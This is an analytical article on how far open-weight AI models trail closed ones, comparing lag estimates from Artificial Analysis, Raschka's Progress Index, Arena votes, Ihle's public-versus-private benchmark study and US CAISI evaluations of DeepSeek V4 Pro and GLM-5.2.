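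The 2.2-month lag for V4 Pro may be an underestimate. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarises a talk in which a speaker from Artificial Analysis called V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were five and four and a half months old, respectively, when V4 Pro came out. "Comparable" is a loose word, but the speaker's general view was that open models had kept pace with closed ones, which is more cautious than saying they were catching up. US government evaluators also got a different figure for V4 Pro.

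### A forecast for 3 December 2026

Around June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) projected when open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on the Intelligence Index. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, saw the lag shrinking reliably from about the summer of 2024. He fitted a straight line to it, which reached zero around 3 December 2026. He offered the date partly as a joke and explained why he doubted it.

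A line like this depends heavily on the last few points. Using only the figures in the table above, a line from DeepSeek V3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro falls by 0.48 months per month and reaches zero in September 2026. A line from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5.2, released less than two months after V4 Pro, falls by 0.36 months per month and reaches zero in late March 2027. Dborin's line was steadier because it used more data, but a single new release could still have moved his projected date a lot.

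There was also no particular reason to expect the lag to follow a straight line. Open-weight developers can shorten it by copying closed models' methods faster, but copying alone can't bring it to zero, because that requires releasing a model at least as good as any closed one.

Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run, and averaged the lags month by month. The line through these averages was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it grew moderately.

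### Why the index converged and most of its parts did not

These two results look contradictory, but both can be right. The index averages scores, while Dborin's second calculation averages lags.

Suppose closed models gain *r* points a month on a test, and open-weight models are *L* months behind on it. The open-weight models are then about *r* × *L* points short. Adding up these shortfalls with each test's weight *w* in the index gives the score gap on the whole index. Dividing that by the index's own monthly gain turns it back into months:

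lag on the index ≈ sum of (*w* × *r* × *L*) ÷ sum of (*w* × *r*)

The lag on the index is therefore an average of the lags on its tests, weighted toward those on which closed models are improving quickly. A test on which closed models hardly improve has almost no effect, however far behind the open-weight models are on it. In the invented example below, five tests have equal weight in the index. Closed models gain 2 points a month in coding and a quarter of a point a month on each of the other four tests.

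| | Lag in coding | Lag on each other test | Plain average of the five lags | Lag on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 months | 3 months | 5.4 months | 11 months |
| End | 1.5 months | 6 months | 5.1 months | 3 months |

The index lag falls by eight months even though open-weight models have fallen further behind on four of the five tests. Dborin found a similar pattern and attributes much of the overall improvement to coding. The real data are messier because closed models improve in jumps and a different model may lead on each test. Also, at least half of the 18 benchmarks were outside the nine-test index, and one of the 18 was a coding index, which itself combines tests.

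Which average is more useful depends on what the reader needs from a model. The index lag is a reasonable guide for someone who mostly wants help with programming. The plain average suits someone who doesn't know which ability will matter, but it weights tests that barely separate the models as heavily as tests that separate them well.

### The position on 3 December

Sebastian Raschka, who writes the newsletter Ahead of AI, happened to publish a new measurement on the day Dborin had named. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis had launched in October to track models over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory, so it works on the same principle as the ECI.

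Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was about three months, so the forecast of zero was wrong.

Two days earlier, Amazon (2026) had published the weights of Ergo, which it called a "frontier open-weights model". Raschka gives Ergo a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached almost six months before. The best American open-weight model was thus about three months behind the best Chinese one.

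Dborin's result for the separate benchmarks held up better than his date. In Amazon's own runs of DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, and both beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had about 71%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where models carry out scientific research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%. Open-weight models had caught up with strong closed models on one coding test and were nowhere near them in science. (Amazon's comparison left out the two newest closed models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.)

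Raschka's figures for earlier models also cast doubt on the original trend. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from the release of the first closed model at the same level to the publication of the open model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 days |
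| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |

R1's lag is exactly the time since o1-preview's release. The first and last lags differ by only a week, and a line through all four would have given little reason to predict that the lag would soon vanish. Four selected models are too few to rule out a decline in between, and the table omits DeepSeek V3, which has the longest lag in yaroslavvb's data. But the steep fall on the Intelligence Index seems to depend heavily on V3's long lag at the start.

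The 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro includes 12 days when Moonshot was selling access to the model but had not yet published its weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out.

### Three points behind, or twelve, or twenty-six

Open-weight models were very close to the frontier on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model 55 points and fourth place. Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before, though Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were still to be released.

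Four days later the gap was four times as large, because Artificial Analysis had introduced version 5 of the index. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped to 46. Moonshot also had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models that people could download, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored 32, which was 26 points below Opus 5.5.

The published weights and scores show where most of the 12 points came from.

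| Test | Weight in the index | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 (hard physics problems) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
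| Five other tests | 50% | | | about 1 point or less |

Almost the entire gap comes from half of the index. On the other half, which covers office work, factual knowledge and ordinary command-line tasks, the two models were nearly level overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis could have made the gap much smaller or larger by choosing different weights.

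That doesn't make version 5 worse than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis removed three older tests and based 60% of the index on tests with private questions or answers, which are harder to train for. But privacy can't fully explain the wider gap. The two tests that contributed most to it were Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* doesn't list either as private. Both seem to test abilities that open-weight developers have worked on less, or that are harder to copy.

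The gap grew again in November, this time because closed models improved. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2* gives Anthropic's new model 65 points, about 19 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro had in October. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Opus 5.5 with 59. These four closed models were at least a dozen points ahead of the best open-weight model. Closed models were improving so quickly that this was a lag of only three months on the Progress Index.

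### Different tests for each era

Cloutier and colleagues divided the history into three eras and ran a separate set of tests for each, because they think it is a mistake to use one set throughout. Researchers design a benchmark to separate the models of their own time, so it is too hard for earlier models and too easy for later ones. The tests for early chatbots included school mathematics and short programming problems. The tests for agents covered software engineering, web research, command-line work and banking.

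Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and settings people would have used when each open model came out. They set the best result in each era to 100, so scores are comparable only within an era. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 scored 78 in the reasoning era and Kimi K2.6 scored 56.3 in the agent era, but this doesn't mean Kimi K2.6 was weaker.

The table compares the catch-up times behind their claim that catch-up time is halving with how often the leading closed developers released new models. The 17-month catch-up time starts in March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

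| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Wait | Average time between closed releases | Closed releases per wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

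The waits roughly halved, but closed developers also began releasing models about four times as often. Open models trailed by at least as many closed releases in the agent era as in the first era. Each release may now be a smaller step, so counting releases measures ability no better than counting months. But the count suggests that much of the shortening reflects a faster pace across the industry.

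The halving also depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the first model of the agent era. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the analysts' own tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2, the lag is less than a third shorter than in the reasoning era.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that delaying a model's release for safety testing is not new. They estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training the underlying Mythos model, compared with 218 days for GPT-4. They are responding to the objection that closed companies now spend longer on safety testing, which would give open developers time to catch up.

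These results suggest that the lag has shrunk since 2023, though less steeply than on the Intelligence Index. They differ from the Progress Index on R1. Raschka's method counts the January 2025 version as matching o1-preview after 130 days. Cloutier and colleagues found that version 12.1 points below the first reasoning model, so they counted the May version as the match instead, which doubled the lag.

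### Votes on Arena

Arena, the voting leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, has no fixed set of questions, because users type their own requests. It turns their votes into ratings with a method borrowed from chess, in which a win against a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than a win against a weak one. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

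chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points means winning about 53%.

Stanford HAI (2025), the institute that publishes the annual AI Index, found that the best closed model's Arena rating was 8.04% higher than the best open-weight model's in January 2024 and 1.70% higher in February 2025. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. At typical ratings of 1,200 to 1,400, they correspond to a lead of roughly 100 points at first and 20 to 24 points later. This means users preferred the closed model in nearly two-thirds of votes at first and in just over half later.

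DeepSeek V3's record lag of 9.8 months on the Intelligence Index dates from December 2024, two months before Arena showed the gap almost closed. R1 came out in between, which explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from what the index and Arena measure. Many Arena requests are ordinary and several models can answer them well, so users choose by tone, length or layout. Two models can therefore be nearly tied in votes even when one is far better at problems that few users ask about or could check.

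The investor Tunguz (2026) notes that Arena ratings reflect what people prefer in open-ended chat, not skill in reasoning, coding or agent work. The ratings are still useful, because models can't memorise the questions in advance. Votes don't always make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than tests do. Small open-weight models, for example, passed the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond six months before they passed it on Arena.

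Arena now also runs Agent Arena, which ranks models using signals from people's real work with agents rather than votes between two answers. These signals include whether users confirm that a task is done, praise or complain, correct the model, or see its commands fail. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese news site IT Home, reports results for Kimi K3.1 Pro from more than 17,500 long sessions. Its estimated net improvement over the average model was 5.1%, up from 0.9% for Kimi K3. It ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall, behind twelve closed entries.

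## Public and private benchmarks compared

In May 2026, *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 8–10 months on tests with private questions, about twice the 4–6 months on tests that anyone can download. Håvard Tveit Ihle, an AI researcher, posted the study and runs WeirdML, one of the private tests in it.

The study has about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private.

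| Subject | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K (school word problems), MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Knowledge and science | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | |
| Programming and agent work | Aider Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages), Terminal-Bench | WeirdML, METR time horizon |
| Puzzles and common sense | | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind a visual pattern), SimpleBench |
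| Long texts | | FictionLiveBench |

On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups have no benchmarks in common, which makes it more likely that the trend is real, but they cover some of the same models, so one unusually good or bad release affects both. If only Chinese open-weight models are counted, the lag is almost the same from July 2024 onwards but notably longer before that, when Meta had the best open-weight models.

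### Starting and stopping the clock

On most of the benchmarks, Ihle's team set a level at every 5 percentage points. For each level, they measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. Each lag is one data point, dated to the open-weight model's release. If the same two models were the first to cross several levels of one benchmark, the team counted only one of those lags.

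As an example, the table applies the 5-point rule to SimpleBench's leaderboard as it stood in November 2025. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Each question has six possible answers, and many contain a trick. A model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*.

| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
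| 30% | o1-preview, 41.7% | DeepSeek R1, 30.9% | 4.3 months |
| 35% | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 (May version), 40.8% | 8.5 months |
| 40% | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 (May version) | 8.5 months (same pair, not counted again) |
| 45% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46.4% | none yet | nearly 9 months so far |
| 50% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51.6% | none yet | nearly 8 months so far |

These five levels yield only two data points, 4.3 months in January 2025 and 8.5 months in May. The first is fragile because R1 cleared the 30% level by only 0.9 points, about two questions. If it had just missed, the first open-weight model to reach 30% would have been Alibaba's Qwen3 235B in April, and the wait would have been 7.5 months.

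The rule also slightly favors open-weight models. It counted the May version of R1 as having caught up at 40%, even though that model never reached o1-preview's score.

The method assumes that each benchmark has results for every important model, which is rarely true. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore reviewed each data point and rejected those where it judged that an untested model would probably have crossed the level earlier and changed the wait a lot. Ihle's team overruled some of these judgments, each time to restore a rejected point.

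### WeirdML

In WeirdML, a model has to write a program that learns from an unfamiliar dataset. One task is to tell which of five shapes is hidden among 512 scattered points, and another is to predict who won a beginners' chess game from the list of moves. The model gets five attempts at each task and receives its accuracy after each one. Only the best attempt counts. Each program may run for up to two minutes on an old graphics card. Ihle has publicly described six tasks and keeps the details of the others secret.

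In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* measured the lag on WeirdML alone. It put the lag between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B at 13 months, while Epoch AI counted 16. The paper's figure is lower because it counts from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the earliest available one that could handle the benchmark's long inputs.

Eleven months after o1-preview's release, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly caught up with DeepSeek's R1, but no open-weight model had matched o1-preview. The study concluded that the lag was not shrinking, but called this tentative because it had little data.

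The wait went on for some time after that, at least for Chinese developers. Kimi K2 Thinking came out nearly 14 months after o1-preview and scored 42.1%, according to Aigazine's *Kimi-K2 becomes China's best open-source AI model*. That is about the level of the full o1 but below o1-preview's 48%. Among open-weight models, only OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120B ranked higher. (The set of tasks has changed slightly over time, so small differences between scores from different dates mean little.)

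In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, Ihle estimated how long a human researcher would need for the tasks that the best models can do, and found that this time doubled about every five months. At that pace, a closed model that is 8–10 months ahead can handle tasks three or four times as long as an open one can. The time estimates are uncertain, because language models made them and Ihle's own estimates for three tasks were several times lower, but this hardly affects the doubling time.

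### Training towards the test

Ihle's team thinks that developers of open-weight models leave some benchmark questions in their training data, tune their models to do well on particular tests, or both. Developers can tune for a test without training on its actual questions because, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, it is easy to build many practice tasks that closely resemble a public test. Lambert expects Chinese labs to keep up on any test that somebody can imitate this way.

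But this shortens the lag only if open-weight developers do it more than closed ones. If both sides gain five points from it, the lag stays about the same. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear right behind the best closed models. But he calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their results to overfitting alone.

Lambert names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as two of the few unusual tests on which open-weight models are very far behind, and says the models are unexpectedly strong on countless other tests. Those two make up a quarter of the private group, so a different choice of private tests could well have given a shorter lag.

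The time open-weight models took to match o1-preview mostly fits the idea that their developers train towards the test, since it was shorter on public mathematics tests than on SimpleBench and WeirdML. METR's private tasks are an exception, because R1 matched o1-preview on them as quickly as in mathematics.

### Faults in third-party hosting

An open-weight model can also score badly because someone is running it badly. Large models need expensive hardware, so evaluators usually rent access to them from a hosting company. The developer often sells access too, but Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says that developers' services often guarantee less data security than other hosts. Evaluators with private questions therefore tend to avoid the developers' services, and WeirdML, METR and FrontierMath all use outside hosts for this reason. Closed models don't have this problem, because their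 developers run them.

Epoch ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and others allowed less text than they advertised. Amazon's service ran gpt-oss-120B at the same reasoning effort on all three settings Epoch tried. GLM-4.6's scores ranged from about 80% to below 40% across 15 hosts, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A careful evaluator would see a narrower range, because Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally doesn't do in published results.

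Other comparisons found smaller differences. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported gpt-oss-120B scores on a mathematics competition ranging from 93.3% on most hosts to 80% on Amazon's. Two hosts had already corrected their faults. Nine months later, *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosted versions of the same model and still found a spread of 12.5 points, which it traced to faster versions that store the weights less precisely. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the official service for its Kimi models and other hosts, and attributes many of the odd scores that users had noticed to wrong settings.

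Faults like these make the lag look longer than it is, especially on private tests. They could explain part of the difference in lag between public and private tests, but probably not all of it. The best closed score on SimpleBench rose by about 2.4 points a month between September 2024 and November 2025. To add four months to the lag there, poor hosting would have to lower open-weight models' scores by about 10 points. The worst hosts do lower scores that much, but evaluators compare hosts and try to reproduce known scores before trusting a host.

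Epoch also found that hosts serve new models noticeably worse than established ones. This could matter a lot, because a lag ends when a new open model catches up with a closed one. However, the lag is counted to the open model's release date, not the test date, so an evaluator can still get the right lag by repeating the test after the host has fixed the fault.

Whether this is an error depends on the question. People who rent an open-weight model from a bad host do get a worse model, but results from those hosts are irrelevant to what a skilled user could do with the downloaded weights.

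### Private questions that closed developers have seen

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the private questions. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for all but 50. If it had trained on them, its models, but not those of other closed developers, would have reached score levels too early, and the lag would look longer than it is.

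The study also came out before Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026. Those errors could have lowered the scores of both open-weight and closed models, so it is hard to tell whether they lengthened or shortened the measured lag.

The study counts the two ARC-AGI tests as private, but their organiser calls the tasks "semi-private". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks have passed through commercial services and might have leaked. Testing a closed model sends the tasks to its developer's servers, while testing an open-weight model sends them to a hosting company that usually has no part in training it. Any leak would therefore mostly help closed models and make the lag look longer. The effect may be small, because ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to keep the data.

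FrontierMath and ARC-AGI account for four of the eight private benchmarks, and leaks of their questions would exaggerate the difference between private and public tests. Questions from the other four could also leak, since anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's service has to send the developer the questions.

### Luck, self-reported scores and missing models

Test scores depend partly on luck, and the first model to cross a level has often been lucky. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a level early. About 35 of the 51 models on SimpleBench's leaderboard in November 2025 were closed. The extra chances make the lag look too long, but probably not by much. If luck typically moves a score by 2 points, the best of five equally good models will score about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best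 of two about 1.1 points too high. The difference of about 1.2 points equals half a month of progress at SimpleBench's pace.

Self-reported scores are mainly a problem for public benchmarks. Developers themselves reported about 70% of the GSM8K scores and most of the MMLU scores. For Humanity's Last Exam, Ihle's team had almost no independent results for Chinese open-weight models, so they added five scores from public or self-reported sources. Those five scores account for every open-weight crossing on that test. If developers exaggerated their scores, the lag measured on public benchmarks is too short.

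There is some evidence that developers don't exaggerate their benchmark scores much. Epoch AI compared developers' claims about GPQA Diamond with its own results for one leading model from each of eight developers. DeepSeek claimed 71.5% for R1, and Epoch measured 71.7%. Meta's claim for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points higher than Epoch's result, and OpenAI's for GPT-5 was 1.2 points higher. None of the differences was statistically significant. The comparison covers only one test, though, and developers may report less carefully on others.

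Missing models probably also lengthen the measured lag. Epoch AI prioritizes testing new models from the leading labs, and many open-weight models get tested late or not at all. If the first open-weight model to reach a level was never tested, the measured lag extends until a tested one reaches it. Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for rejecting such points, and nobody knows how often it was wrong. Human corrections only added points, so the final data may include some that a stricter judge would have left out.

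A single missing result can affect the study's findings. When the study came out, ARC Prize had not published an ARC-AGI-2 score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. US government evaluators had measured 46%, but Ihle left this out because they had used a different set-up. In reply to a reader, Ihle agreed that an official score near that level would probably have added a data point with a lag of about five months behind closed models from November 2025. That is well below the 8–10 months the study reports for private tests.

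Most of these errors make the private lag look too long or the public lag look too short, so the true difference between them is probably less than four months. It is unlikely to be zero, because SimpleBench and WeirdML both show long lags, and each has a single independent evaluator who runs every model in the same way.

### Differences between skills

Ihle's team also sorted the benchmarks into four kinds of skill. The lag was clearly longest for reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private. Open-weight models might be worse at reasoning or at tests their developers can't prepare for, and it's impossible to tell which from these data. The team thought that privacy probably mattered more and that there was too little data to say much about skills.

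Open-weight models may also have a real strength in knowledge and science, which would look like an effect of public questions because all four tests of those subjects are public.

A fairer comparison would use public and private tests of the same skill. Three public benchmarks and two private ones test mathematics, but they differ widely in difficulty. The private ones are FrontierMath and its hardest tier, whose problems can take a specialist hours or days, while GSM8K, one of the public ones, has word problems for schoolchildren. If open-weight models took longer to catch up on FrontierMath, the reason could be its difficulty rather than the fact that it is private. The best test would be a new set of private questions as similar as possible to an existing public set.

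### Real work

Ihle's team suspects that the lag is even longer in real work, but calls this speculation. Even private benchmarks tend to use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers train on many such tasks. Big closed labs probably have more varied data, more business customers to learn from, and less need to impress people with test scores. If those advantages matter, benchmarks of any kind will understate the lag.

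This guess is reasonable, but the difference between public and private tests only weakly supports it. Keeping questions private stops developers from preparing for a test, but it doesn't make the test resemble anyone's job. Sorting shuffled image pieces or spotting trick questions is no closer to office work than a public programming test is.

Tests of professional work would be better evidence. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of tax tasks from a company that sells training data to AI developers, the best closed model scored 10.8% and no open-weight model scored above 1.6%. But Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.4%, below the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.2%, and scores this close to zero barely separate the models. The lag in months at the 10% level can't be measured yet because no open-weight model has reached it.

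## Lag in US government evaluations

The US government also tests open-weight models on private questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported on 1 May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months. By DeepSeek's own test results, V4 Pro was level with models only about two months old.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading models from China, so it compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open-weight models with closed ones. In 2026 the two comparisons have been mostly equivalent.

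### From answers to a score

Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses a form of item response theory, but it starts from individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Epoch's formula also has a steepness parameter for each benchmark, which CAISI leaves out because the simpler version predicts results well. The simpler version treats every question as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. That can't be quite true, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question but can't produce a working program by guessing.

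For the V4 Pro report, CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also weighted the benchmarks within each subject equally.

CAISI sets its scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, as in Arena's ratings. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance means odds of 9.) V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a difference of 460 points:

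10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task are therefore about 14 times lower than GPT-5.5's. How much lower its success rate is depends on the task. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed 88% of the time. That falls to 39% on a task GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, and to 7% on one it solves half the time.

Average scores make the difference look smaller because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose GPT-5.5's odds of solving each task are 14 times V4 Pro's, and GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance of solving half the tasks and a 40% chance of solving the rest. GPT-5.5 will average about 70% and V4 Pro 46%. The odds calculated from those two averages differ by less than a factor of three.

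CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, as CAISI's comparison implies, American models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. An error of 28 points would then change the lag by only about two weeks, far less than the choice of tests does.

### Where V4 Pro fell behind

The table shows V4 Pro's results on all nine tests that CAISI gave it. The GPT-5 scores come from CAISI's December 2025 report on another Chinese model. That report covered only some of these tests.

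| Subject | Test | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | V4 Pro (Apr 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Software | PortBench | | 60% | 78% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | | 63% | 79% | 46% |
| Science | FrontierScience | | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 87% | 91% | 96% | 90% |
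| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% |

In mathematics and science, V4 Pro was within six points of GPT-5.5 and roughly level with or ahead of Opus 4.6. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on three tests that DeepSeek's technical report did not feature: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench (in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language), and CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 difficult hacking puzzles). On the tests the report did feature, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

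Those three tests strongly influence the result. CTF-Archive-Diamond was V4 Pro's only hacking test, ARC-AGI-2 was its only abstract reasoning test, and PortBench was one of its two software tests. Together, the three make up half of the total weight of the nine tests in the table. The mathematics tests have little influence because nearly every model does well on them. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, is 511 points below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale but only about two problems behind it on PUMaC.

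CAISI's conclusion that V4 Pro performs like GPT-5 is harder to explain. V4 Pro beat GPT-5 by 3 to 11 points on all four tests for which the table has both scores. It was probably ahead on ARC-AGI-2 too, since Ihle judged that closed models reached about V4 Pro's level there in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out. For the two models to be level overall, GPT-5 must have been clearly better at something else, most likely hacking or PortBench. CAISI may also have changed some settings between the two reports, which would make the shared scores less comparable.

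V4 Pro's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 puzzles and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. The eight-month lag may still be right, but it seems to depend heavily on a few tests.

### GLM-5.2

Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. AISI also placed it near Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks.

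On these figures, the lag fell from eight months to six in less than two months. But GLM-5.2's scores were hardly better than V4 Pro's. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the hacking puzzles, against 32% for V4 Pro. On the other seven tests that both models took, their scores were within about two points of each other, and GLM-5.2 did slightly worse on PortBench.

Part of the improvement probably comes from a change of tests. The 15 benchmarks behind the new estimate don't include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. If CAISI still weighted subjects equally, dropping abstract reasoning also raised the combined share of mathematics and science, where Chinese models do best, from two-fifths to half. But CAISI also added ExploitBench, which worked against GLM-5.2. This benchmark requires a model to build attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for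 GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

The six-month lag has some independent support. Cloutier and colleagues used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. But GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

Zhipu had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, scoring 42% against 60%. This resembles the disagreement over V4 Pro and fits the idea that Chinese developers train towards public tests. GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in hacking than overall, which fits that idea less well, because Zhipu reported no hacking scores and so had little reason to tune the model for those tests.

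### Earlier and later reports

CAISI's first report in the series, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. The report did not give a lag in months.

The December report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI gave no lag in months either, but the scores allow a rough estimate. On the SMT mathematics test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 92%, so its lag there was at most three months. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, it scored 56%, while Claude Opus 4, released more than five months earlier, scored 67%.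 CAISI's later results for V4 Pro continued this pattern, in which Chinese models were close behind in mathematics and much further behind in long tasks that involve tools.

CAISI wrote that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which describes a fairly steady lag. Its evaluations can't show much of a trend in either direction, because they gave no lags in months for 2025 and used a different set of tests in July 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* therefore went further than the evidence when it took the V4 Pro report to mean that Chinese models were losing ground.

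CAISI's six-month estimate for GLM-5.2 appears to be its most recent for overall ability, since two later assessments covered only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI published an assessment of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

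### Objections to CAISI's results

Outsiders can't check private tests such as PortBench, which CAISI had not yet described in detail when it published its V4 Pro results, though it planned to. But the secrecy of the tests can't explain V4 Pro's weak hacking results, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and V4 Pro trailed by more on it than on either private test.

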